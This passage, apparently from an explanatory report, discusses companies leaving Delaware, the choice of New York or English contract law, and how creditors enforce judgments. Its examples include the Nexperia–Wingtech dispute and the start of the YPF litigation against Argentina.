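The departures from Delaware, nicknamed "DExit", have received a lot of attention given how few there have been. Analysis Group's *DExit Trends* counts 33 listed companies worth at least $250 million that left for another state between January 2024 and 1 July 2026, and five that moved in. The 33 departures equal about 1% of the 3,579 companies of that size that were headquartered in the United States and listed on the main American exchanges at the end of June 2026, and a somewhat larger share of those chartered in Delaware.

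The lost revenue is even smaller. If all 33 had paid the maximum tax, Delaware would be losing about $8 million a year, or 0.4% of the $2.05 billion its Division of Corporations brought in during fiscal year 2025. The number of corporations on its register grew by 24,000 in 2025. But revenue has been roughly flat for two years, and Spotlight Delaware quotes a former state finance secretary who called that "totally unprecedented" when stock markets were so strong.

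Initial public offerings (IPOs), in which companies first sell shares to the public, are better evidence of what companies choose when they have less to lose by going elsewhere. Analysis Group found that Delaware's share of IPOs fell to 77% in 2025, then rose to 87% in the first half of 2026. Its share by market value in those six months was only 7%, because SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, went public as a Texas corporation valued at $1.77 trillion, far more than all the others combined. Four of the five largest IPOs were still by Delaware corporations.

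*DExit* (2026), a post on TheCorporateCounsel.net, reports a count less favourable to Delaware. In data from the investment bank Houlihan Lokey, Delaware had just under 62% of 2025 IPOs and Nevada had nearly 17%. Analysis Group leaves out small companies and those incorporated abroad, so the two figures may cover different sets of companies.

Founders and large shareholders are behind many of the moves. Cravath's lawyers identified 49 public companies that had proposed leaving Delaware by March 2026. Forty of them had a founder in charge, a shareholder with more than a third of the votes, or a main business in technology or a related field such as biotechnology. Klausner's theory may help explain why the moves are concentrated in technology. If companies and their lawyers leave together, they can build a new network instead of giving one up. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz moved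 to Nevada in July 2025 and urged the companies it had invested in to follow.

Of the twelve larger companies that left Delaware in the first half of 2026, six had a single shareholder with more than a third of the votes. The biggest was Dell, where Michael Dell has 78% of the votes, according to Analysis Group. Foley & Lardner nevertheless treated Dell's proposal to leave as a sign that companies without a controlling shareholder were becoming interested in Texas.

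A few widely held companies have moved as well. The pawnshop operator FirstCash, whose largest shareholder was the asset manager BlackRock with 11%, approved its move with 54% support. At the aircraft maker Archer Aviation, a proposal to move to Texas failed with only 31% support. ExxonMobil, whose largest shareholder has 9% of the votes, moved to Texas in July 2026 with 71% support. Its move is the strongest sign that Texas can attract a giant company without a dominant owner, though Exxon left New Jersey, not Delaware.

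*The Delaware Paradigm, Part Three* (Chekroun, Bansal and Bansal, 2026) predicts that Delaware will keep widely held companies while Nevada and Texas attract controlled ones. Most moves so far fit that prediction.

Investors have not reacted strongly to the moves. SMU Corporate Governance Initiative's *Cross-firm empirical evidence* (2026) measured how 47 companies' shares moved, relative to the market, on the day they announced a proposal to reincorporate. Most of the companies, though not Exxon, were leaving Delaware. The shares fell by an average of 0.22%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If a Delaware charter still added 5% to a typical company's value, a sample of this size should have shown a clear drop.

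The result warrants caution. The study could reliably detect only average effects of about 1.1% or more, and companies that expect a bad reaction may never propose a move. The researchers also hadn't finished checking the announcement dates for 30 of the companies. The reported average falls of 1.11% for Texas and 1.66% for Nevada don't fit the overall figure unless the three remaining companies rose by about 17% each. These subgroup figures may come from an earlier version of the data.

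### What a move leaves in place

A company that leaves Delaware for Texas remains the same legal person and keeps its property, debts and contracts. As with an offshore charter, the main change is the law that governs its internal affairs.

Leaving also depends on the old state's law. Usually the board proposes the move, the shareholders vote and the company files papers in both states. When the travel website Tripadvisor tried to move from Delaware to Nevada, some shareholders sued, arguing that the directors and the controlling shareholder wanted weaker law to protect themselves. Delaware's Court of Chancery was prepared to review the move for fairness, which could have made leaving much harder. In February 2025 the Delaware Supreme Court reversed that decision and applied the deferential business judgment rule. It held that any benefit to the people in control was too speculative unless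 they were trying to escape a specific lawsuit.

The departures provide little evidence about whether a company can escape national control, because all 33 companies in Analysis Group's count moved to another American state. However, Delaware's secretary of state said that most of the companies that went public in 2025 and did not pick Delaware incorporated abroad, particularly in the Caribbean.

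A home state can also use its power over a company that has few employees or buildings there. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has its headquarters in San Francisco, but it began as a Delaware nonprofit. In December 2024 it proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's control of its business. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, could intervene because her office supervises charities formed in the state. After talks with her office and California's attorney general, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control.

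Jennings allowed the revised plan to go ahead that October by issuing a statement of no objection. Under its terms, the nonprofit appoints the directors of the new for-profit company and can remove them. On safety and security, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits. A safety committee of the nonprofit's board can stop the release of a model, and OpenAI must give the attorney general advance notice of significant changes in its governance.

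An ordinary Delaware corporation does not need the attorney general's approval to reorganise, and the state usually gets involved in disputes over its governance only when a shareholder sues. OpenAI's charitable status gave Jennings much more influence over it than she would have had over Tesla. California's attorney general also negotiated separate commitments from OpenAI, because the charity operated and held assets there.

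## Choosing New York or English law for a contract

A company's contracts, not its charter, determine what it has promised its suppliers. The Delaware buyer and the Korean manufacturer chose New York law for their contract, although neither company is from New York and the servers were going to Virginia. The sentence that records such a choice is called a governing-law clause, and it matters most when the rest of the contract is unclear.

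### One unclear sentence under two laws

Suppose the contract makes the price due "six months after delivery" and adds a charge of 1% a month for late payment. The servers arrive in two shipments, one in January and one in April. The whole $50 million is due in July if "delivery" means the first shipment, and in October if it means the last. If the buyer pays in October, the first reading adds three months of late charges, or $1.5 million. While negotiating, managers on both sides wrote emails assuming that the six months would start with the last shipment, and the buyer wants the judge to read them.

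Under New York law, the judge can use the emails to interpret the contract only if its wording is ambiguous. Here the wording has two reasonable meanings, so the judge can consider the emails, and the buyer would probably win.

Under English law, the judge asks what a reasonable person who knew the background would take the words to mean. The judge cannot use the negotiations to interpret them, even if they are ambiguous. The House of Lords, then the United Kingdom's highest court, kept this rule in *Chartbrook v Persimmon* (2009). The supplier has a better chance under this rule because the judge will look only at the rest of the contract, the background and commercial sense. The buyer could instead ask the court to correct the document, but would have to prove that both companies had agreed on the last shipment and written the agreement down wrongly.

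A clause that names only "New York law" can also bring in rules that the parties overlooked. The United States and South Korea have both joined the CISG, a United Nations treaty on international sales of goods. The treaty applies to a sale between companies in the two countries unless they exclude it, and American courts generally treat it as part of New York law. It lets judges consider the parties' negotiations even when the contract's wording looks clear. *An Empirical Study of Dispute Resolution Clauses in International Supply Contracts* (Coyle and Drahozal, 2019) examined 157 contracts between companies in different countries. The parties expressly excluded the treaty in 39% of them and adopted it in less than 1%. The rest did not mention it.

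### Choosing a law with no link to the deal

Courts do not have to accept the parties' choice of law. Many American courts can disregard it if another state has a materially greater interest in the dispute, that state's law would have applied without that choice, and the chosen law would violate one of that state's fundamental policies. A company signing a contract can find it hard to predict how a judge will apply this test several years later.

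In 1984, New York removed much of the doubt about whether parties to large contracts could choose its law. According to the law firm Smith, Gambrell & Russell, the legislature wanted to bring certainty to the matter. Section 5-1401 of the *General Obligations Law*, as published by FindLaw, lets parties to a transaction worth at least $250,000 choose New York law even if the contract has no reasonable relation to the state. The section excludes contracts for labour or personal services and for personal, family or household services.

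Under a second statute, published by the New York State Senate as *§ 5-1402. Choice of forum*, a person can sue a foreign company in New York if the contract chooses New York law, the transaction is worth at least $1 million and the company has agreed to submit to New York's courts. The server contract easily meets both statutes' thresholds.

A later order for $600,000 of spare parts would meet only the lower threshold. The Korean supplier and the Delaware buyer could still choose New York law, but New York counts both as foreign corporations. Transnational Litigation Blog's *The Small Potatoes Problem with New York Forum Selection Clauses* explains that the state's courts may therefore lack the power to hear the case, even if the contract names them.

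England sets no minimum amount for contracts that choose its law. Its courts apply the Rome I Regulation, a European Union law that the United Kingdom kept after leaving the EU. The regulation lets parties choose a law with no connection to their deal, but if everything else about the deal is in one other country, that country's mandatory rules still apply. English judges accepted unconnected choices long before the regulation. In 1939, the Privy Council upheld a choice of English law in a case about herrings shipped from Newfoundland to New York on a Nova Scotian company's ship.

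### How often companies choose each law

Eisenberg and Miller (2009), in *The Flight to New York*, studied 2,882 contracts that American public companies filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission in 2002. New York law governed 46% and Delaware law 15%. New York's lead was very large in financing contracts. Delaware law was rare outside mergers and business trusts, even though many public companies have Delaware charters.

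These companies had to file only contracts material to their business, so the sample leaves out routine purchases. New York's share might also reflect how much business takes place there, since it is a financial centre. Sanga (2014), in *Choice of Law*, adjusted for this by comparing how often contracts chose a state's law with how much contracting took place in that state. If a state had 5% of the activity and 10% of the clauses, for example, companies would be choosing its law twice as often as its activity predicted. Among nearly one million filed contracts from 1996 to 2012, only Delaware and New York law were chosen more often than the states' activity predicted.

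New York's share of the clauses in Sanga's data was 27.3%, well below the 46% that Eisenberg and Miller found. The mix of contracts may explain some of the gap. Employment agreements and share plans made up more than a third of Sanga's contracts, and Eisenberg and Miller found no preference for any one state in employment agreements.

The 157 supply contracts that Coyle and Drahozal studied, filed between 2011 and 2015, are the closest match to the server purchase. In 102 of them, an American company was buying from a foreign one. About 99% of the contracts chose a governing law. New York appeared in 59 clauses, and England, California and Delaware appeared in 15 each. In 72 contracts, the parties chose the law of a place with no connection to either of them, including New York in 46 and England in 10. Nearly half of the contracts came from the pharmaceutical industry, and only three had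 no American party.

The results look different when most of the companies are not American. Coyle and Drahozal summarise a study by the law professor Gilles Cuniberti of 4,427 disputes before the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), a Paris-based body that administers arbitrations. More than half of the parties in ICC cases typically come from Europe. Between 2007 and 2012, companies had chosen English law as a neutral law in 11.2% of the disputes, Swiss law in 9.9%, and the law of any American state in only 3.6%.

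Newer figures also show English law in a strong but not dominant position. ICC's *Dispute Resolution 2025 Statistics* (2026) reports that 95% of new cases involved a governing-law clause. English law governed 113 cases, or 13%, and the laws of American states together governed the same number. Brazilian law came next with 54. CMS's *ICC dispute resolution statistics 2025* puts the American total a year earlier at 69.

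English law's share is much higher at the ICC's London counterpart, the London Court of International Arbitration. Kingsley Napley's *The International Data Insights Report* (2025), a law firm's article on Law Society figures, puts it at 78% of cases in 2024, and the law firm Reed Smith puts it at 83% in 2023. Companies that choose a London institution probably already favour English law, so these figures are weak evidence of its popularity elsewhere. In Hong Kong, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *HKIAC publishes 2025 statistics* (2026) counts 17 governing laws in the disputes companies took to the city's main arbitration centre in 2025, and lists Hong Kong law ahead of English law.

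Many of the figures for English law come from organisations with an interest in promoting it. In *Global position of English law in 2025* (2025), the Law Society, which represents solicitors in England and Wales, cites a rise in the country's legal exports from £6.27 billion in 2020 to £9.02 billion in 2024 as a sign of strong demand. But exports measure lawyers' fees, which can rise even if no more contracts choose English law. The *Commercial Courts Report 2025* (2025) from Portland, a communications firm that advises on litigation, highlights a record 93 nationalities among litigants in London's commercial courts, but also reports that the percentage of litigants from abroad fell by 3%.

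### Why New York and England

Neutrality explains why a company might refuse its counterparty's law, but not why it would accept New York's. The law of Nebraska or Uruguay would be just as neutral in most deals. New York law is not very neutral for the Korean supplier, since its customer is American. Coyle and Drahozal counted the choice of a state's law as neutral when neither company came from that state, even if one came from elsewhere in the United States.

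Predictability is a better reason to prefer New York law to Nebraska law. For *Context Matters* (2015), Kostritsky asked American merger lawyers how they chose a governing law. One gave the example of two companies that might be willing to use Nebraska law but worry that the state's courts had decided too few business cases. Lawyers who had chosen Delaware law most often gave the volume of its case law as their main reason, and most of those who had chosen New York law ranked case law among their top three reasons.

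Jody Kraus and Robert Scott argued that sophisticated companies choose New York because its judges keep closely to the written words of a contract. If so, the popularity of New York law would be evidence that companies want courts to read contracts strictly.

Kostritsky's results give this theory little support. She interviewed 15 lawyers and sent a survey to the 812 who had worked on 343 merger agreements from the first half of 2011. Half of those who answered the question on strictness thought New York and Delaware courts interpret contracts equally strictly, while 36% thought New York courts were stricter. Only about a third of the lawyers gave New York's contract law as the main reason for choosing the state's law, though this was the most common answer.

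The lawyers also said they mostly made the choice themselves. Of the 100 who estimated the client's influence, 64 put it at 20% or less. One said the choice "is not given any conscientious thought". A clause the client barely considered is weak evidence of what the client wants from a court.

Lawyers sometimes choose a law with a particular dispute in mind. Suppose the seller of a company states that it has no unpaid taxes. The buyer learns before the sale closes that this is false, completes the purchase anyway and then sues. Kostritsky explains that Delaware law allows the claim unless the contract rules it out, while New York law allows it only if the buyer learned the truth from someone other than the seller. A buyer's lawyer may therefore prefer Delaware. The parties can also keep New York law and write a different rule into the contract, which one lawyer said was the usual response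 to an unwelcome rule.

Kostritsky concludes that lawyers give the choice moderate thought. She rejects the idea that they simply copy old clauses, partly because 109 of them were willing to answer a long survey on the subject. But 703 lawyers did not reply, and those who cared least about governing law may have been the least likely to answer, so the survey may overstate how much thought the choice usually gets.

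The wording of the clauses suggests much copying. If the buyer accuses the supplier of lying about how much electricity the servers use, the claim is for fraud, not breach of contract, and a clause that merely applies New York law to "this agreement" may not cover it. Coyle and Drahozal found that 80% of their contracts did not address this problem. They also point out a flaw in a phrase used in 88 of the 157 contracts, which applies the chosen law "without regard to" its conflict-of-laws principles, the rules for deciding which place's law applies. Section 5-1401 is technically one of those rules, so a court that took the phrase literally could ignore the statute that makes the clause enforceable.

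Government bonds show how quickly lawyers fix such problems. Nearly all bonds that governments sell under foreign law use New York or English law. In 2009 experts in both places warned that the usual clause might not cover claims outside the contract. Choi, Scott and Gulati, in *Why Are (Some) New York Governing Law Provisions Longer and Less Intelligible*, tracked the clauses in government bonds from 2000 to 2020. Lawyers soon added "non-contractual" to almost all English-law bonds. New York-law bonds changed much more slowly, and none used that term.

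If lawyers had considered each clause afresh, the warning should have had a similar effect on both groups. Choi and colleagues suggest that the groups differed because of how their firms work. Several big English firms have specialists who follow legal changes and update standard documents, while most American firms make changes one deal at a time. They call their evidence preliminary. The warning followed a new European regulation in England but a series of court decisions in the United States, and New York lawyers may have had less reason to worry. The study also covers only one type of clause, which most dealmakers consider obscure.

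Using the same law as everyone else can be valuable, even when lawyers copy the clause without thinking. Sanga finds suggestive evidence that the growing use of New York law comes from network effects, the same mechanism Klausner proposed for Delaware charters. Sanga thinks the shift toward Delaware and Nevada law has more to do with where companies are incorporated.

Standard forms make it more useful to choose the same law as others. Banks and companies trade most privately negotiated derivatives under the ISDA Master Agreement, a form written by the International Swaps and Derivatives Association. A derivative is a contract whose payments depend on something else, such as an interest rate. The form's main text stays the same from deal to deal, and the parties record their own choices, including the governing law, in a schedule. For decades the form offered two governing laws, English and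 New York. The association added Irish and French versions in 2018, as Britain prepared to leave the European Union. When a court interprets the form, a bank with thousands of these agreements can apply the ruling to all the agreements governed by the same law. It would lose that advantage if it accepted a different law from each customer.

Creditors can often find bank accounts and other assets to seize in New York or London, which may also help. But only 39% of Eisenberg and Miller's contracts named a court for disputes, so most of the companies that chose a law did not name a court near those assets. Merger lawyers gave the court more weight. In Kostritsky's survey, 85% said that the choice of forum had at least a moderate effect on the choice of law, and her interviews suggested that clients cared more about the forum.

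New York has also worked to attract contracts. *The Market for Contracts* (Miller and Eisenberg, 2009) describes active competition among states for them. Lawyers' habit of choosing New York or English law helps both keep their lead, but the habit lasts more easily when the law works reasonably well and the other side's lawyers already know it.

### What the chosen law cannot control

If the supplier has a security interest in the servers, the contract's choice of New York law cannot determine whether that interest ranks ahead of a claim by the buyer's bank, which never agreed to that choice. Public.Law's *N.Y. Uniform Commercial Code Law Section 1-301* lists subjects on which a contract generally cannot override the state's commercial code, including the law that applies to security interests. To protect its claim, the supplier would normally file a notice in Delaware, where the buyer is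 incorporated. Virginia law would determine which claim ranks first, because the servers are there. American states have very similar rules on this subject, so the supplier loses little by being unable to choose.

Bankruptcy can also change the effect of a contract. After Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008, some of its customers relied on a clause in the ISDA form that lets one party withhold payments while the other is in default. Metavante, an American company, stopped paying Lehman under a New York-law contract without ending it. In 2009 a bankruptcy judge in New York ordered it to pay. But in 2012 the English Court of Appeal held that customers who had English-law contracts with Lehman's London business could withhold payment for as long as the default lasted. The New York decision relied heavily on American bankruptcy law, so Metavante might have lost even if its contract had chosen English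 law.

Sanctions can stop a payment the contract requires. If the United States imposed sanctions on the Korean supplier, the buyer could not lawfully pay it from Virginia without a licence, even if English law governed the contract. The German bank UniCredit faced a similar problem after guaranteeing obligations to a Russian company, RusChemAlliance. The guarantees were governed by English law and provided for arbitration in Paris. UniCredit refused to pay because of European Union sanctions, and RusChemAlliance sued in Russia, where a 2020 law gives local courts power over disputes involving sanctions. In 2024 the UK Supreme Court upheld an order requiring the company to drop the Russian case. A Russian court then threatened UniCredit with a €250 million penalty, and in 2025 the bank persuaded the English Court of Appeal to lift the order it had won.

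The English courts could step in because they held that the choice of English law also covered the arbitration clause. Parliament has since changed that rule. Kingsley Napley's *2025 in review* (2026) explains that, unless the parties expressly agree otherwise, the arbitration clause now follows the law of the seat, the place whose courts supervise the arbitration. For guarantees like UniCredit's, that would be French law.

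A state may also refuse to let companies avoid its rules by choosing another law. Louisiana tells its courts to disregard clauses in insurance policies that apply another state's law. After Hurricane Ida damaged property in Louisiana in 2021, the owners sued their insurer, Starr, in a federal court there. Their policy specified New York law and courts, and Starr had the case moved to New York.

Transnational Litigation Blog's *Anti-Comity and N.Y. General Obligations Law 5-1401* describes Magistrate Judge Valerie Figueredo's ruling. She found that Louisiana law would have applied under the ordinary test, but that New York law governed the policy because it covered about $22 million of property and fell within section 5-1401. A New York appeals court had earlier refused to enforce a similar clause that violated a Washington statute. Figueredo did not follow that decision because she thought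 rulings by New York's highest court gave the section a wider reach.

The blog argues that the statute helps companies evade other states' mandatory laws, though it accepts that large businesses benefit from a predictable rule. Starr's clause worked because a court in New York applied it. If the case had stayed in Louisiana, the judge might well have applied Louisiana law to the same policy.

The supplier faces a similar risk if its contract chooses New York law but does not name a court. It might have to sue in Virginia, where the judge would decide whether to accept the clause and, if so, apply another state's law. One of the lawyers Kostritsky interviewed always chose the law and the court together because she feared that an Ohio judge would put an Ohio "spin" on Delaware law.

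## Courts: from a broken contract to seized assets

Suppose the server contract names New York's courts as well as New York law, and the buyer is still running the machines after the six months but hasn't paid. To collect its $50 million, the supplier has to win a judgment and then find property that someone will seize for it.

### From summons to judgment

The court needs jurisdiction, the legal power to decide a case against a particular defendant. The buyer gave New York's courts that power by signing a contract with a clause that accepted their jurisdiction. Without that clause, the supplier could have sued in Delaware, where the buyer is chartered, because an American state's courts can hear almost any claim against a company chartered there.

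The supplier then has to serve the buyer, which means formally delivering the court papers. This is easy with a Delaware company, which has a registered agent. Serving a company abroad can take months, since some countries, including China, require foreign litigants to go through a government office. When the Dutch chipmaker Nexperia sued its Chinese parent, Wingtech, for $2 billion in November 2026, Wingtech replied that it had not yet formally received a summons, according to Global Times' *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit* (2026).

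A buyer that expects to lose might use the wait to move its money. The supplier can ask a New York judge for an attachment, an order that holds some of the buyer's property until the case ends. The supplier must show that it will probably win and that it has a specific reason for the order, such as evidence that the buyer is hiding assets. It must also post a bond in case the order turns out to be wrong. English judges can go further and forbid a defendant from disposing of assets anywhere in the world. The US Supreme Court held in 1999 that federal judges cannot freeze a defendant's unrelated assets in this way to protect an ordinary claim for money.

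The lawsuit may be short. The companies might argue about whether "delivery" meant the first shipment or the last, but the answer affects only the late charges. Once six months have passed since the last shipment, the buyer owes the price on either reading, and a judge can award it without a trial. If the buyer ignores the case, the judge can enter a default judgment, as happened to the Ooki DAO.

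After judgment, New York normally adds simple interest of 9% a year, or $4.5 million a year on $50 million. An appeal does not automatically stop the supplier from collecting, but the buyer can usually stop collection by posting a bond for the full amount. If the appeal fails, the supplier can collect from the insurer or bank that backed the bond.

### Finding and seizing assets

The supplier, not the court, has to find the buyer's money. The supplier's lawyers can require the buyer, its banks and its customers to answer questions about what the buyer owns and who owes it money. Without first asking the judge, they can also send a bank a notice that forbids it to pay out the buyer's deposits. A sheriff or marshal then collects the money from the bank.

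A notice served on a bank's New York branch does not cover deposits at its foreign branches, a rule that New York's highest court reaffirmed in 2014. If the buyer keeps $40 million in the same bank's Singapore branch, the supplier can instead ask a court to use New York's turnover statute, which lets it order the debtor to bring property to New York and hand it over. WilmerHale's *Second Circuit Vacates $16.1 Billion Judgment in Long‑Running Litigation Against Argentina* (2026) notes that federal judges in New York have used the statute even for property that foreign states hold abroad.

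The notice works because the bank obeys it, but the turnover order needs the buyer's own compliance. If the buyer refuses, the judge can hold it in contempt and fine it, and in serious cases can jail officers who are within the court's reach. These penalties threaten a company with a working data centre in Virginia much more than one that has already moved everything abroad.

The servers are easier to seize. The US Constitution requires Virginia to respect a New York judgment, so the supplier can register it with a Virginia court without proving the debt again. A sheriff can then seize the servers and auction them. The buyer could stop the seizures by filing for bankruptcy, and the supplier would then have to share the buyer's assets with the other creditors.

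### Recognition abroad

If the buyer has cash in a Dublin account, the supplier has to ask an Irish judge to recognise the New York judgment as a debt, because no constitution requires an Irish court to respect it. The judge would check that the New York court had jurisdiction by Irish standards, that nobody obtained the judgment by fraud, and that it does not offend Irish public policy, but would not normally rehear the contract dispute. Other countries have their own tests, and some refuse to enforce foreign judgments without a treaty.

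Under the 2019 Hague Judgments Convention, a member's courts must enforce a judgment from another member if the case had one of several listed connections to the country that decided it, such as the defendant being based there. They cannot reconsider whether the first court decided correctly, but they can refuse enforcement for reasons such as fraud or lack of proper notice. The convention covers claims such as an unpaid bill for servers. Arthur Cox's *UK signs the 2019 Hague Judgments Convention* lists the subjects it excludes, including insolvency, intellectual property, carriage of goods and arbitration.

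The convention took effect in September 2023 between Ukraine and the European Union, except Denmark. Uruguay followed in 2024 and the United Kingdom in July 2025. By August 2026 it bound 33 members, according to *2019 Judgments Convention enters into force for Andorra* (2026) from HCCH, the organisation that administers the treaty. The United States has signed the convention but not ratified it, and neither South Korea nor China is a member.

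The treaty therefore does not help enforce a New York judgment, but it would help if the two companies had chosen London's courts. A 2005 Hague convention already covered English judgments when a clause in the contract gave English courts exclusive jurisdiction. Its members include Singapore, Mexico, Switzerland and the European Union's member states, according to HSF Kramer's *Hague 2019 Judgments Convention comes into force in UK* (2025). The 2019 convention extends similar treatment to many English judgments in cases without such a clause.

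### What the claim is worth

A rough formula brings these steps together:

**value of the claim = p × J × s − c**

Here p is the supplier's chance of winning, J is the sum the court would award, s is the share of that sum the supplier could collect, and c is the cost of the lawsuit and collection. Suppose the supplier has a 90% chance of winning $50 million, expects to collect 80% of it, and would spend $2 million. Its claim is worth 0.9 × $50 million × 0.8 − $2 million, or $34 million.

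If the buyer agrees with those estimates and would also spend $2 million on lawyers, it expects to lose $38 million by fighting, of which $36 million would go to the supplier. Any settlement between $34 million and $38 million leaves both companies better off than a lawsuit. Seizure can widen that range because the buyer may lose much more than the supplier gains, as it would if the sheriff got $30 million for servers that cost the buyer $50 million to replace.

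They may fail to settle if they disagree about the odds. A buyer that thinks the supplier has only a 50% chance of winning expects to lose $22 million, including its own costs, so it won't offer $34 million.

Full voluntary payment requires a stronger threat than settlement does. A buyer that cared only about this lawsuit would not pay $50 million to avoid an expected loss of $38 million. But if the supplier had a 98% chance of winning and could collect everything, the buyer would expect to lose $51 million by refusing, even before late charges. A solvent buyer that doesn't dispute the invoice is usually close to that position. It may also pay because it wants to buy from the supplier again, or because other suppliers would hear about a default.

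The table keeps the other numbers the same and changes only the share that the supplier can collect.

| Share collectible | Value of suing to the supplier | Buyer's expected loss if sued |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $43 million | $47 million |
| 80% | $34 million | $38 million |
| 40% | $16 million | $20 million |
| 10% | $2.5 million | $6.5 million |
| 0% | −$2 million | $2 million |

If the supplier can collect less than about 4.4% of the judgment, suing isn't worthwhile, because the expected recovery is less than the $2 million cost. The buyer then has little reason to settle, even if it is certain to lose in court, because it can guess that the supplier won't sue. A supplier that foresaw this would not have shipped on credit.

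Legal costs can have the same effect on a small claim. With the same odds, the expected recovery on the later order for $600,000 of spare parts is $432,000. If the lawsuit would cost $500,000, the supplier is better off writing off the debt.

### How courts affect firms that never sue

If the threat of a lawsuit makes companies keep their promises, good courts should change how firms trade even when nobody goes to court. They should matter most for goods made for a single customer. Suppose the Korean manufacturer builds servers to fit an unusual cooling system in the Virginia data centre. Nobody else wants them, so once they are finished the buyer can threaten to reject them unless it gets a discount. A manufacturer that expects this may refuse the order. Standard servers are less risky because it can sell them to someone else.

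Economists call spending on such goods relationship-specific investment. Nunn (2007), in *Relationship-Specificity, Incomplete Contracts, and the Pattern of Trade*, measured how much each industry relies on inputs that require it. A carmaker, for example, buys many parts designed for its own models, while a flour mill mostly buys grain that has a market price. Nunn combined this measure with trade flows and ratings of countries' legal systems, and found that countries that enforced contracts well specialised in goods that depend on tailored inputs. By his estimate, contract enforcement explained more of the pattern of trade than physical capital and skilled labour combined.

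Countries with good courts often have other advantages, such as stable governments. Exporters of complicated goods may also push for better courts, so the effect could run from trade to courts as well. Nunn tried to address these problems by using the origins of countries' legal systems, many of which colonial powers imposed long before modern trade patterns developed. Bajo-Buenestado (2018), in *Relationship-specificity, incomplete contracts, and the pattern of trade*, looks at natural resources and argues that Nunn's result does not hold for every industry.

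For *Courts and Relational Contracts* (2002), Simon Johnson, John McMillan and Christopher Woodruff used a 1997 survey of about 300 manufacturing firms in each of Poland, Slovakia, Romania, Russia and Ukraine. One question was whether a manager would buy from an unfamiliar supplier that offered an input for 10% less than the current one. Managers who believed that courts could enforce agreements were more willing to try the new supplier and gave new customers more credit. Courts mattered much less between firms that had already traded for a long time.

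This is close to the Korean supplier's situation when it first sells to the buyer. But the evidence is about what managers believed, and a trusting manager might have confidence in both courts and strangers without one causing the other.

Johannes Boehm and Ezra Oberfield, in *Misallocation in the Market for Inputs* (2020), compared Indian states, which share a national contract law but have courts that work at very different speeds. They measured delay by the average age of pending cases in each state's high court. In states with slower courts, factories that needed tailored inputs spent less on materials from other firms and did more stages of production themselves. They used the age of the courts to check whether delay was the cause, because older courts have had longer to build up a backlog, regardless of what local factories make. Their model implies that reducing the worst delays would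 raise manufacturing productivity by several percent in many states.

In the formula, delay can greatly reduce what a claim is worth. Suppose money costs the supplier 10% a year and the court awards no interest. If the supplier has to wait five years for the $36 million it expects to recover, that money is worth only about $22 million today.

Each study has weaknesses, but they use different data and reach similar conclusions. They also suggest that courts are more useful for starting new relationships and buying specialised goods than for keeping existing trading partners honest.

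### Nexperia and its Chinese factories

Nexperia is based in the Netherlands and supplies basic chips to carmakers and electronics companies. Its Chinese parent, Wingtech, owns it through a subsidiary, Yuching Holding. In September 2025 the Dutch government intervened to stop Nexperia from moving operations to China. Nexperia then began a separate case in the Enterprise Chamber, a division of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that handles disputes inside companies.

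After an emergency hearing on 7 October 2025, the chamber suspended Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, who also founded Wingtech. Evertiq's *Nexperia CEO suspended after Dutch intervention, China exports blocked* (2025) reports that the judges saw valid reasons to doubt that he was managing the company soundly. They also appointed a temporary director with a casting vote and placed all but one of Nexperia's shares with an administrator. Rechtspraak's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia* (2026), a summary from the Dutch judiciary, explains that Yuching still owns the shares but has temporarily lost its voting majority. It kept control of one share so it could attend meetings and receive information.

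Zhang stopped acting as chief executive and the Dutch company came under new control, but its Chinese operations did not. Nexperia (2026) accuses their managers of ignoring instructions from headquarters, withholding payments from other parts of the group, opening unauthorised bank accounts and misappropriating company seals. Chinese companies use these seals to sign contracts and bank documents, so whoever holds them can often act for the company.

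Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026) gives Wingtech's side of a bitter dispute. The company says it has acted with restraint and has not disrupted the business. But the Dutch Enterprise Chamber found that a rift between Nexperia's Chinese divisions and the rest of the group had severely disrupted production. In February 2026 the court ordered an investigation and kept its earlier measures in place.

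Nexperia's Chinese operations were large enough to survive on their own. Before the dispute, about 70% of its shipments came from a plant in Dongguan that assembles and tests chips, according to the head of the Chinese business. The Chinese business had relied on the rest of the group for silicon wafers. Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026) reports that it began looking for other sources in late 2025 and that the plant has resumed operations. The Dutch side is adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines.

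Courts in both countries have since acted against the other side. In August 2026 a court in Dongguan froze 2.14 billion yuan (about $300 million) of Nexperia's assets. On 11 November the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech to withdraw two claims in China and stop interfering with Nexperia's business. One claim was for all of Nexperia's shares, free of charge, if the Dutch investigation continued. Most breaches of the order carry a fine of €5 million per violation or per day, up to €300 million in total, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026), which draws on Wingtech's filings.

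Wingtech says it will appeal and that the order has no legal effect in China. Dutch officials cannot collect the fines in Dongguan, but Wingtech cannot safely ignore them even if Chinese courts agree with it. It still owns a large Dutch company through Yuching, and a creditor with a Dutch judgment might be able to pursue that stake.

As of early December 2026, Zhang remains suspended and the administrator still holds the shares. Court-appointed officials are asking whether outside investors would buy a majority or minority stake, but say they are not currently preparing to sell a majority. Nexperia has recorded one-off losses of $1.18 billion after losing control of five Chinese subsidiaries, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units* (2026). Its total revenue in 2025 was $2.04 billion. The Dutch parent may own these subsidiaries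 on paper, but to control them it needs Chinese managers, banks and officials to act on its instructions.

### The YPF judgment against Argentina

Foreign states are harder to collect from than companies, and the claim against Argentina over the oil company YPF was very large. Argentina privatised YPF in 1993 and sold some of its shares on the New York Stock Exchange. To reassure investors, YPF's bylaws said that if the government ever took back control, it would first have to offer to buy the other shareholders' shares at a price set by a formula.

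In 2012 Argentina took 51% of the shares from YPF's Spanish owner, Repsol, without making that offer. A government official called the requirement a "bear trap". Argentina later paid Repsol $5 billion. Petersen, a pair of Spanish companies, held about 25% of YPF's main class of shares and had planned to use YPF's dividends to repay the loans that financed the purchase. The dividends stopped, and Petersen went bankrupt. Petersen and Eton Park, a New York hedge fund with about 3%, sued Argentina in New York.

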